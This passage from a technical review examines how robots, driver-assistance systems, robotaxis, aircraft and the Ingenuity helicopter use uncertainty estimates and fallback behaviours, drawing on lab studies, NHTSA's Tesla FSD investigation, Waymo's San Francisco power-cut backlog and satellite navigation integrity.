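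Jones and colleagues compared successful and failed runs instead of plotting variance against error, and found lower variances in the successful runs. They also measured how well the alarm recognised failures with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The best setting scored between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the task. An alarm that goes off in every run would score 0.67 if half of the runs fail, and the most sensitive settings scored 0.67 too. So disagreement contains information about failure, but Jones and colleagues searched for the best setting, so it may do worse on new runs.

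It also missed an important kind of failure. Sometimes the arm placed a vial slightly wrong in the rack while the variance stayed below the limit, and the rule-based controller either never took over or did so too late to fix the problem. Jones and colleagues want to add force sensors, which could detect contact with the rack directly.

Switching to the rule-based controller wasn't always safe either. Jones and colleagues counted a safety violation whenever the arm dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. In the lifting task, ten networks without the switch had no violations, while the rate with the 99% limit was 0.7%. The rule-based controller sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. In the insertion task, the violation rate with the switch was between 23% and 35%, and they found no safety benefit from switching.

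They also ran the task of moving an object between instruments on a physical arm, but report neither the number of trials nor a success rate. The ensemble ran inside the simulator and sent joint positions to the arm. This shows that real motors can carry out the commands, but it doesn't test whether the variance rises when a real sensor fails.

### Unfamiliar images and instructions

Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into robot movements. An ensemble of them takes a lot of compute because each policy is a large network. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from a single policy by comparing its internal features for a new observation with those for its training demonstrations. All the tests ran in simulation, on ten household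 tasks.

The score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is more certain near data it has seen. With only one stored example at distance $d$, the score is about

$$u = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. It is 0 at the stored example, 0.63 at distance $\ell$ and 0.98 at twice that distance. With thousands of examples, the formula also accounts for their similarity to each other. It doesn't use the robot's actions or their results, so it measures unfamiliarity and not the chance of failure.

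Keller and colleagues calculated one version of the score from the features of images, instruction and robot state, and another from the part of the network that produces movements. They compared both with the disagreement between two separately trained policies. In the table, 100% means altered starting observations always scored higher than normal ones from the same task, and 50% is chance. The test covered 25 starting scenes per task (ten for the two-policy score) and three training runs.

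| Change to the starting observation | Input features | Movement features | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera black | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 84% | 89% | 79% |
| Light at 40% | 80% | 84% | 77% |
| Target object three-quarters hidden | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| Mild noise in both images | 58% | 59% | 59% |
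| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Average of all 17 changes | 81% | 86% | 80% |

The single policy did at least as well as the pair on average. All three scores were weak at detecting a biased hand position, but a separate score that used only the robot's state detected it every time. The bias was probably easy to detect because the hand starts each task in nearly the same place. Later in a task, a position that is wrong by 3 centimetres might look normal.

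A frozen camera image was also hard to detect. Keller and colleagues froze the wrist image for 60 steps during a task, starting from two scenes per task. The score that used only the wrist image was at chance (48%), as expected for a repeated frame. The three scores for the whole policy reached 65% to 70%, perhaps because the old image no longer matched the rest of the input.

Separate scores for each input could help match the response to the fault. A high score for the wrist camera would be a reason to check that camera, and a high score for the instruction would be a reason to ask the person to rephrase it. Keller and colleagues propose this but didn't test whether it improves the outcome.

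### Referral to another policy

Keller and colleagues tested a different response, in which the robot hands uncertain cases to a second policy before moving. The second policy stands in for a human helper. It learned from the same demonstrations as the first, but with half of the training samples altered, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction.

Both policies succeeded in 79% of runs with normal observations. With altered observations, the second policy succeeded in 71% of runs and the original in 58%. The difference depended strongly on the fault. When the wrist camera's image was black, the second policy succeeded in half of the runs and the original in none. When the target was partly hidden, the second policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the original, so handing over hurt performance even though the robot had good reason to be uncertain.

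The next table shows how well each score works for choosing which cases to refer, where 0 matches random choice and 1 matches choice with perfect hindsight. The first two columns come from an earlier test with normal observations, in which the original policy had trained on fewer tasks than the second policy. The last column compares cases within the same task and includes the altered observations. Each policy ran three times from every starting observation.

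| Score | Normal input, across tasks | Normal input, within tasks | Altered input, within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement features | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Input features | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement of two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Entropy of one policy's actions | 0.29 | 0.06 | |
| Entropy of the language model's output | −0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Number of demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | | |

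Entropy, which here measures how widely one policy spreads its own predictions, was a much worse guide than disagreement or unfamiliarity for choosing between tasks. But counting the training demonstrations for each task worked as well as any score. The results in the first column therefore mainly show that a score can be used to identify tasks the policy hasn't learned, and they provide little evidence about bad sensor data.

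The results for altered observations are more relevant, and they show a small but fairly clear advantage for the movement features over two policies. With that score, the original policy could keep 76% of the cases while overall success stayed within two percentage points of the rate from giving every case to the second policy. That would be useful if the helper were a person with limited time, but if the helper is another network, it would be simpler to use the second policy all the time.

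The second policy was trained on the same kinds of faults that appeared in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how referral would work for faults that neither policy was trained on. It also didn't test handing over control in the middle of a movement, which tipped objects in the laboratory simulation.

### Slowing down for unfamiliar or noisy images

The idea of reverting to a safer controller when images look unfamiliar predates these studies. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, doubted that ensembles and dropout would give accurate uncertainty for images very different from the training data. They instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a poor reconstruction indicates that an image is new.

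A camera-guided robot with a novelty check drove 50% faster than a safe baseline in familiar surroundings. When it didn't recognise what it saw, it slowed by about a third and returned to the baseline's behaviour. A robot that always drove at the baseline speed would presumably be just as safe in new places, so the benefit of the novelty check is the time it saves in familiar ones.

In *Trustworthy navigation with variational policy in deep reinforcement learning*, Bockrath, Ernst and colleagues (2025) tested a less explicit response called Trust-Nav. Their simulated wheeled robot has a Bayesian policy network similar to Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp's, so each action also has a variance. They trained the network on clean input, then tested it with either random noise at seven levels or small disturbances designed to mislead it, running 200 episodes per level.

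The variance of the actions rose sharply once the signal was less than about 100 times as strong as the disturbance. As random noise increased from the lowest to the highest level, Trust-Nav's average reward fell from 916 to 911, while that of a similar network without variances fell from 837 to 683. That network already scored lower with almost no noise, so part of the difference does not come from recognising bad input.

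Bockrath and colleagues also observed that the robot slowed down and hesitated before turns when the variance was high. They didn't measure this, and the robot had no rule for being careful. It could only drive forward, turn left or turn right, each at a fixed speed. It drew its actions at random from the predicted distribution, so what looked like caution may have been random switching between turning and driving forward. The paper reports rewards but not the number of collisions, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

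### Alarms that come after the collision

On a physical robot, a correct alarm can still come too late. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (2021), Yuhas, Feng and colleagues put a novelty detector, trained to recognise a clear lane, on a Duckiebot, a small educational robot car with a Raspberry Pi computer. With no sensor faults, the car drove towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away and had to stop when the image became unfamiliar.

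The car stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs, though in 20 of those it stopped within 20 centimetres of the obstacle. It hit the obstacle in the other five. In every run, the novelty score exceeded the threshold for at least one image taken before any impact, but in the five collisions the computer finished processing that image only after the car had crashed.

The camera took 30 images a second, but the detector processed only about seven per run and skipped the rest. Its processing time also varied widely, so some cars crashed even though they had photographed the obstacle earlier than cars that stopped. Yuhas and colleagues suspect the operating system caused this variation, because it doesn't guarantee when a program will run. A simulation that pauses while the network calculates would have counted all 40 detections as successes.

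In *Demo Abstract* (2022), a later demonstration with the same kind of car, the detector always responded within 800 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, the delivery robot from the first section would travel 1.6 metres in that time, then another metre while braking. It could stop in time for a pedestrian 6 metres away, but not for one who stepped out 2 metres ahead.

Larger models make the problem worse. Based on the times Keller and colleagues report, computing the input features takes about 0.1 seconds per starting observation, the movement features 1.1 seconds, and the disagreement between two policies 4.7 seconds. An arm that hasn't started moving can wait that long, but the delivery robot would have reached the pedestrian by then.

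### Faults from light, leaves and covered cameras

Physical faults often last as long as their cause, unlike the random noise in most simulations. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes hardware tests of a wheeled robot driving along a corridor 2.5 metres wide. Strong infrared light overexposed its depth camera, and visual conditions disturbed the software that estimates motion from images. Such errors can make a robot's software report movement when the robot is still. Five readings taken under the same infrared light would share much of the error, so the averaging that worked for the simulated arm would remove little of it.

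*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports tests with a physical arm in ten tabletop scenes, where scattered or stacked objects are hard to perceive in different ways.

Whether a robot can manage without a sensor depends on the task. In *CAP* (2026), a humanoid robot with a fully covered camera climbed stairs in all five trials, but failed all 15 trials on platforms, gaps and mixed terrain. With the camera partly covered, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. A controller therefore can't judge the risk from the amount of missing data alone, because the risk also depends on the terrain. Outdoors, plants also caused errors in the robot's depth images that the simulator's noise didn't include.

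### What an unnecessary interruption costs

The Duckiebot's threshold was low enough that one in five ordinary images would exceed it. If successive images were independent, a car on an empty lane would have a 79% chance of a false stop within seven checks. The true chance is lower because successive images are similar, but the 40 runs don't show how often the car would stop unnecessarily, since all of them had an obstacle. In the later demonstration, the car reached the end of a clear track without a false alarm.

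In that demonstration, confetti thrown in front of the car as artificial snow triggered the emergency stop as intended. However, the novelty detector shared a processor and two gigabytes of memory with the object recognition program, which became much slower as a result. A monitor can therefore make a robot less safe in ordinary conditions, even if it never raises a false alarm.

Most alarms can be false when failures are rare, as with the delivery robot's encounters. Suppose a laboratory arm's alarm catches 90% of failures and interrupts 10% of successful runs. Its F1 score would be 0.9 in a sample with equal numbers of failed and successful runs. The failure rates below are from ten networks without the switch.

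| Task | Failures in 1,000 runs | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 70 | 63 | 93 |
| Insert into rack | 450 | 405 | 55 |

In the lifting task, about 60% of the alarms would be false. False alarms do little harm if the rule-based controller still finishes the job, only slowly. They do more harm if a chemist has to come to the laboratory for each one, or if a handover at the wrong moment tips a vial.

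*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small unicycle robot that practises in a simulator made of an ensemble of learned models. A practice run ends when the models' uncertainty gets too high, so the robot doesn't learn from predictions that are probably wrong. After 11 minutes of driving on the real robot to collect data, its policy clearly outperformed a conventional planner. The robot had no sensor faults. Uncertainty limited what it learned from but did not control how carefully it drove, whereas in the quadrotor and car tests by Kahn and colleagues, uncertainty slowed the vehicles.

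## Investigations of driver assistance and robotaxis in service

Tesla's driver assistance system has kept driving on public roads in poor visibility without warning drivers in time. Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem during a power cut, when they sent so many requests for help that they blocked streets. Neither company has disclosed whether model variance triggers its safeguards, so these failures are evidence about warnings and fallbacks in general, and only indirectly about variance.

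### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat has to supervise it. It relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

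The count later rose to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either missed common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

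When a system fails to detect a vehicle and gives no warning, the fault is silent. Nothing prompts the planning software to slow the car, as in the simulation where Grabowsky and colleagues deleted other cars from the map.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

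On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), goes further in its criticism than its predecessors of the same title. It raises concerns about the detection system both as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated, and it adds six recent incidents to analyse. NHTSA still didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

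### The delay between fog and braking

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many of them about timing. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility once the conditions come into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. It also asks whether the car slows down, brakes or steers before handing over control.

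At road speeds, a car can travel a long way during these combined delays. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a dust cloud comes into view, hiding a stationary truck 150 metres ahead. The delays below are invented.

| Time (s) | Event | Distance to the truck (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dust comes into view | 150 |
| 2 | Software recognises poor visibility | 100 |
| 3 | Alert sounds | 75 |
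| 4.5 | Driver brakes | 37.5 |

If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 45 metres to stop. It therefore hits the truck at 10 metres per second, even though the software detected the dust with 100 metres left.

Suppose the software also starts to brake gently as soon as it detects the dust, slowing the car by 3 metres per second each second. The car is then down to 17.5 metres per second when the driver takes over, and it stops 25 metres short of the truck. The outcome changes because the car slows while the driver is still reacting, even though detection and the alert come no earlier than before.

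The design of the alert also matters, because a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent message, however early it appears. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It suspects from the crash reports that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

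### What might trigger the alert

NHTSA's letter contains some clues about the detection system. The agency asks for the threshold on the "confidence value" that triggers each alert. It also names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the size of their training data, their classification thresholds and their counts of correct and false detections.

This suggests that Tesla trained separate classifiers on labelled examples of poor visibility, much like the camera-health network that Aher tested. Such a classifier's confidence is separate from the predictive variance of the driving network. The advantage is that the classifier could detect poor visibility in fog even if the driving network were wrongly certain that the road was empty. But a classifier can miss conditions that its training data didn't cover well, and NHTSA asks how many of the examples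 contain fog, glare or airborne dust.

NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause. It asks for any tradeoffs Tesla observed, including changes in the rate of missed detections. This is the same tradeoff as in the delivery robot's 1,000 encounters. Drivers notice needless slowdowns on a clear day but rarely learn about an alert that failed to appear in fog, so complaints alone would push a company towards a threshold that is too high.

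The letter also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A car could use these distances to choose its speed without waiting for an alert. If, in fog, the car could detect a stopped vehicle from at most 40 metres away, reacted within half a second and braked as in the example above, it would have to stay below about 20 metres per second (73 km/h) to stop in time.

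### Tesla's position and the November 2026 release

Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. It has also made much bolder public statements, and NHTSA lists 15 of them and asks whether each is accurate. In one, the company wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, chief executive Elon Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

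During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a technique called "direct photon counting" that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the technique works as described, it would presumably help less in fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

Radar could help there, because its errors have different causes from a camera's. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has requested the emails, tests and data behind it. The title is suggestive, but one can't tell which situations it refers to without the document's content.

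In November 2026, Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD, which reportedly changes how fast the car drives in bad weather. 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026) carries a Chinese version of Tesla's announcement, which describes speed control in school zones and bad weather as "more natural". Nedelea writes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the car should choose "more appropriate speeds" in these conditions. Neither phrase means that the car drives more slowly, since a car that stopped braking for light drizzle would also drive more naturally.

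Tesla also advertises a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical situations, but Nedelea points out that it doesn't give the starting figure or the driving conditions.

FSD already had some form of bad-weather speed limit before version 15. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025), an article on a fan site, describes a tester's drive through a heavy downpour. The car limited its top speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions, but the "FSD degraded" alert didn't appear. One drive is weak evidence, but it suggests that slowing down and showing that alert have separate triggers, so a car might do one without the other.

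Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, NHTSA had apparently not published the answers or a recall decision.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When a car is uncertain how to proceed, it can contact a remote worker, who recommends the safest action but doesn't steer.

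*Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. That is about seven per car if the whole fleet was on the road. But the cars also sent a spike of requests to confirm that it was safe to go. This created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

Videos showed Waymo cars at blocked intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and tow truck operators told reporters that they had spent hours removing the cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and that he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

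Experts quoted by Axios at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote workers. Waymo later blamed the number of requests and didn't mention lost connections. Its account omits the number of requests and the waiting times, so outsiders can't check how much of the problem the backlog caused.

As far as anyone has reported, the cars' cameras worked normally, but the dark traffic lights didn't provide their usual information. Waymo hasn't explained why a car requests confirmation at one dark signal and not at another. The trigger could be a variance, a classifier's confidence or a fixed rule.

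### Why a fleet can't all ask at once

One car asking for help does no harm. Suppose that 20 remote workers serve 1,000 cars and that each request takes half a minute, so the workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car drives for 50 minutes between requests, so the fleet sends about 20 requests a minute, and a car usually gets its answer after half a minute.

During a power cut, each car might need a worker's help after every ten minutes of driving. A single car would lose half a minute each time, or about 5% of its driving time. But if all 1,000 cars need help this often, the workers can't keep up.

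| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 50 min | 10 min |
| Requests answered per minute | 20 | 40 (the maximum) |
| Cars stopped for an answer | 10 | 600 |
| Typical wait | 0.5 min | 15 min |

The figures for the power cut follow from the workers' capacity. If 40 cars a minute get an answer and each then drives for ten minutes, 400 cars are moving at any moment. The other 600 are waiting, and at 40 answers a minute the queue takes 15 minutes to clear.

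A car that weighs the benefit of asking for confirmation against a half-minute wait is therefore using the wrong figure, because the wait depends on what the other cars are doing. Confirmation may well be worth half a minute at a quiet junction on a normal day, but it is hardly worth a quarter of an hour in a blocked intersection.

More workers would help, but the fleet in this example would need about 48 during the power cut, and only ten of them would be busy on a normal day.

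The problem arises because the cars are uncertain at the same time for the same reason. If each of 1,000 cars independently spent 1% of its time stopped, about ten would be stopped at any moment and almost never more than 20. If a shared cause stopped them all together 1% of the time, the average would be the same, but the city would occasionally have 1,000 stationary cars. Testing a single car would not reveal the difference. A shared software model makes simultaneous stops more likely, because cars with the same model tend to become uncertain about the same things.

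In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith observed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have to free particular cars first. He speculates that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests may be poor, which would cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. A jam is hard to clear with software that treats every car as independent. A car that blocks ten others should be first in the queue, but it may not detect that it is blocking them.

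Smith also wants a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition," the industry standards' term for the state that an automated vehicle should reach if it can't continue its trip. Under Smith's proposed minimum standard, pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't pause would not qualify. Waiting for advice in the middle of an intersection would therefore count as a failure of the automated system, even if the advice eventually came.

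### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and says they worked during smaller outages. After the December power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures, closer coordination with the city and updated training for first responders.

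The outage information is a sensible remedy because it addresses the shared cause. A single dark traffic light is surprising, and might reasonably raise doubt about whether the car's cameras have missed something. If the power is out in the whole district, dark lights are expected, and one message can remove that doubt for the entire fleet. The message doesn't help predict whether the driver on the left will wait their turn, though, and some of the requests may have concerned that. Waymo's account contains no figures on how the change affected collisions or near misses.

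For the rest of that Saturday, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. This required someone to see the whole problem, because no car could have worked out from its own uncertainty that the streets would be clearer if they all left in stages.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

Pulling over was the wrong response in an earlier crash in the same city. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision and then tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 6 metres. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would remain stopped after such a crash.

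Clearing the lane is a reasonable precaution after a minor side collision, but it was disastrous here because the software misjudged what had happened. A cautious action may not be safe if the software chooses it from a wrong estimate.

Accounting for uncertainty could have helped only if the software had included other explanations for the impact. Suppose the delay and risk of staying in the lane count as 1 unit of harm, and moving with a person under the car counts as 1,000. Staying is then better whenever the probability of a person under the car is above 0.1%. If the software had assigned a 99% probability to a side collision and 1% to a trapped pedestrian, the car should still have stayed where it was. A variance threshold might have missed this risk because the estimate would have looked almost certain. A yes-or-no event with a probability of 1% has a variance of only 0.0099, compared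 with a maximum of 0.25.

### Crashes avoided leave no report

The nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas can't be converted into a crash rate without knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla described limitations in its data and labels that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

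Without rates, the cases also don't allow comparisons. People crash in fog too, and the nine reports can't show whether human drivers would have done better on the same roads. Nine Tesla crashes and a Waymo traffic jam also can't be used to rank the two systems, since Tesla's has a supervising driver and the two fleets drive in different places and weather.

Investigators can learn little from crash reports about how often caution works. Suppose 1,000 encounters with fog would each end in a crash without a warning. If the warning system works in 990 of them, investigators receive ten crash reports, all with a missing or late warning. They would receive the same ten reports if there had been only ten such encounters and the system had failed in all of them. To tell these two cases apart, they would need records of the drives on which an alert appeared and no crash followed. Similarly, for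 Waymo's 7,000 crossings, nobody has published how many of the confirmation requests stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone.

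## Incident reports from aircraft and spacecraft

Aircraft and spacecraft mostly estimate their positions with formulas that engineers chose, not with neural networks, so their incidents show how cautious control can fail even without uncertainty about what a network has learned. Aviation also has a successful example of cautious control, which pilots have used for more than two decades to decide whether they may fly a satellite-guided approach to a runway.

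### When the error bound forbids an approach

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to several satellites and calculates the position that best fits those measurements. It also calculates a protection level, a bound that the position error should almost never exceed. Each type of approach has an alert limit, the largest position error it can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the pilots are not allowed to fly that approach.

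For altitude, the calculation starts with the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each distance error. A network of ground stations monitors the satellites and broadcasts data from which the receiver derives these values. The receiver then works out how many metres its altitude would shift if the distance to satellite $i$ were wrong by one metre. If this factor is $s_i$ and the errors are independent, the vertical protection level is

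$$\mathrm{VPL} = 5.33\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the altitude. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million cases. Real errors have fatter tails, so engineers inflate each $\sigma_i$ until the normal distribution covers the rare large errors.

Suppose a receiver uses four satellites, two of them 70 degrees above the horizon to the north and south, and two lower to the east and west. The strictest satellite-guided approaches of this kind have a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, and others have a limit of 50 metres.

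| Height of the lower satellites | Standard deviation of each distance (m) | Standard deviation of altitude (m) | Protection level (m) | Permitted at 35 m | Permitted at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 3 | 4.4 | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| 15° | 5 | 7.3 | 39 | No | Yes |
| 40° | 3 | 10.1 | 54 | No | No |

The distances in the last row are as accurate as those in the first, but the satellites are closer together in the sky, so each metre of distance error shifts the altitude by 1.7 metres instead of 0.7.

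This is a chance constraint like the one that limited the delivery robot's speed, but with a much stricter cap. All three links hold. Worse signals or geometry raise the bound, and a bound above the limit rules out the approach. The pilots have safe alternatives, such as an approach that keeps them higher until they see the runway, or another airport. Airliners carry reserve fuel for this purpose.

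### False signals that agree with each other

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position on the assumption that the signals come from the satellites. In spoofing, a ground transmitter broadcasts counterfeit signals that make receivers calculate a false position.

A receiver can often detect a single false distance. It has four unknowns to solve for (three coordinates and its own clock error), so a fifth satellite provides a check. If one distance is wrong by a kilometre, no position fits all five. But a spoofer can broadcast a complete set of false distances that pass this check because they all match the same point 50 kilometres away.

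The protection level doesn't reveal the deception either. Like a Kalman filter's variance, it depends only on the stated errors and the satellites' directions, not on the readings. The receiver in the first row could therefore be wrong by 50 kilometres and still report a bound of 23 metres.

Spoofing became common near conflict zones. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, reported in September 2024 that spoofing had affected about 1,500 flights a day in August, up from about 300 a day in January. Crews described wrong clocks and false terrain warnings. Such reports rarely include the protection level, so they don't show how often it stayed low.

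The airline association IATA reported in 2025 that losses of GPS signal, a separate problem from false signals, had become 220% more frequent between 2021 and 2024. When the signal is lost, the reading is flagged as missing and the crew can switch to another means of navigation, but a convincing false signal raises no flag to prompt the switch.

During spoofing, pilots can usually navigate safely by radio beacons or inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, or ask a controller who can see them on radar. But they need a warning from something other than the protection level, such as a comparison of the satellite and inertial positions. Some aircraft continually correct their inertial position with satellite data, so spoofing can make that position wrong too.

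### Ingenuity's wrong timestamps

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a silent fault on its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes its navigation system, a Kalman filter that combines data from inertial sensors, an altimeter and a downward-facing camera. The filter needs the camera because small errors in the inertial measurements add up quickly.

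NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how the camera corrects these errors. The camera takes 30 pictures a second. The software reads each picture's timestamp, predicts where rocks and ripples should appear at that moment, and compares the prediction with where they actually appear. It attributes the difference to errors in its estimates of position, speed and tilt.

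About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one image, and all later images arrived with wrong timestamps. The software kept correcting for what Grip calls "phantom errors". The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked.

Suppose each timestamp was wrong by one frame, or a thirtieth of a second. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, the helicopter moves 13 centimetres in that time. If it is also tilting at 30 degrees per second, its camera turns by one degree, which shifts the view by another 17 centimetres from a height of 10 metres. The software treats this shift as an error in its estimates. The controller then tilts the helicopter to compensate, and the new rotation creates another false error.

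NASA doesn't report the filter's variance during the flight, but an ordinary Kalman filter would have treated each mislabelled image as a normal reading, so the first link probably failed. Ingenuity survived because of two design choices that didn't depend on its estimate of uncertainty. Its designers had given the controller a large stability margin, so it could tolerate substantial errors, including timing errors, without losing control. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera during the last part of every descent. Once it did, the swinging stopped, and it landed about 5 metres from its target.

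Ignoring the camera was therefore safe, but only briefly, because the inertial errors would have kept growing if the helicopter had done so for the rest of the flight.

### An emergency landing that worked

Engineers then changed the software to tolerate dropped images, which worked for the next 46 flights. On Flight 53, in July 2023, too many images went missing. According to JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023), a release from the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, this triggered a program called LAND_NOW. Ingenuity landed safely after 74 seconds of a planned 136. (The release also mentions several lost images on Flight 6, whereas Grip described one.)

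All three links worked here, although the trigger was a synchronisation failure, not a variance. The engineers had chosen the response years earlier. Chief engineer Travis Brown writes in NASA's *The Long Wait* that landing as soon as possible is almost always the best response. A helicopter can't hover and wait for better information without relying on the same navigation system.

That response could itself have destroyed the helicopter. A software update in October 2022 let Ingenuity shift its landing spot to avoid hazards, including during emergency landings. One month before Flight 53, the team found that hazard avoidance and emergency landing could interact in what Brown calls a "potentially fatal" way. They disabled hazard avoidance during emergency landings just in time. Each function was a reasonable precaution by itself, but testing them separately would not have been enough to find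 the interaction.

### Landing without knowing the sideways speed

In its last weeks, Ingenuity flew over sand ripples with few rocks for the camera to track. On Flight 70, in December 2023, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless terrain it had flown over (JPL, *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*, 2024). Brown later said that the navigation system was starting to struggle but was still within the range of earlier flights.

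On Flight 71, the navigation trouble triggered another emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for, SpaceNews reported from an engineers' briefing. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but appeared undamaged.

Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was meant to be a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find its location. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground with severely damaged rotor blades. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), navigation errors most likely caused a high sideways speed at touchdown. The helicopter then tipped abruptly on a slope, which overloaded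 the blades. Grip cautioned that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might also have contributed.

A small error in estimated tilt can produce a dangerous speed. Inertial sensors can't directly distinguish a sideways acceleration from the pull of gravity on a tilted helicopter, so the software subtracts gravity using its estimate of the tilt. On Mars, an error of one degree leaves a false acceleration of 0.065 metres per second squared. Without camera corrections, the estimated speed is off by 0.5 metres per second after 8 seconds and by 0.8 after 12. The controller steers the estimated sideways speed toward zero, so the helicopter drifts sideways at a speed equal to the error.

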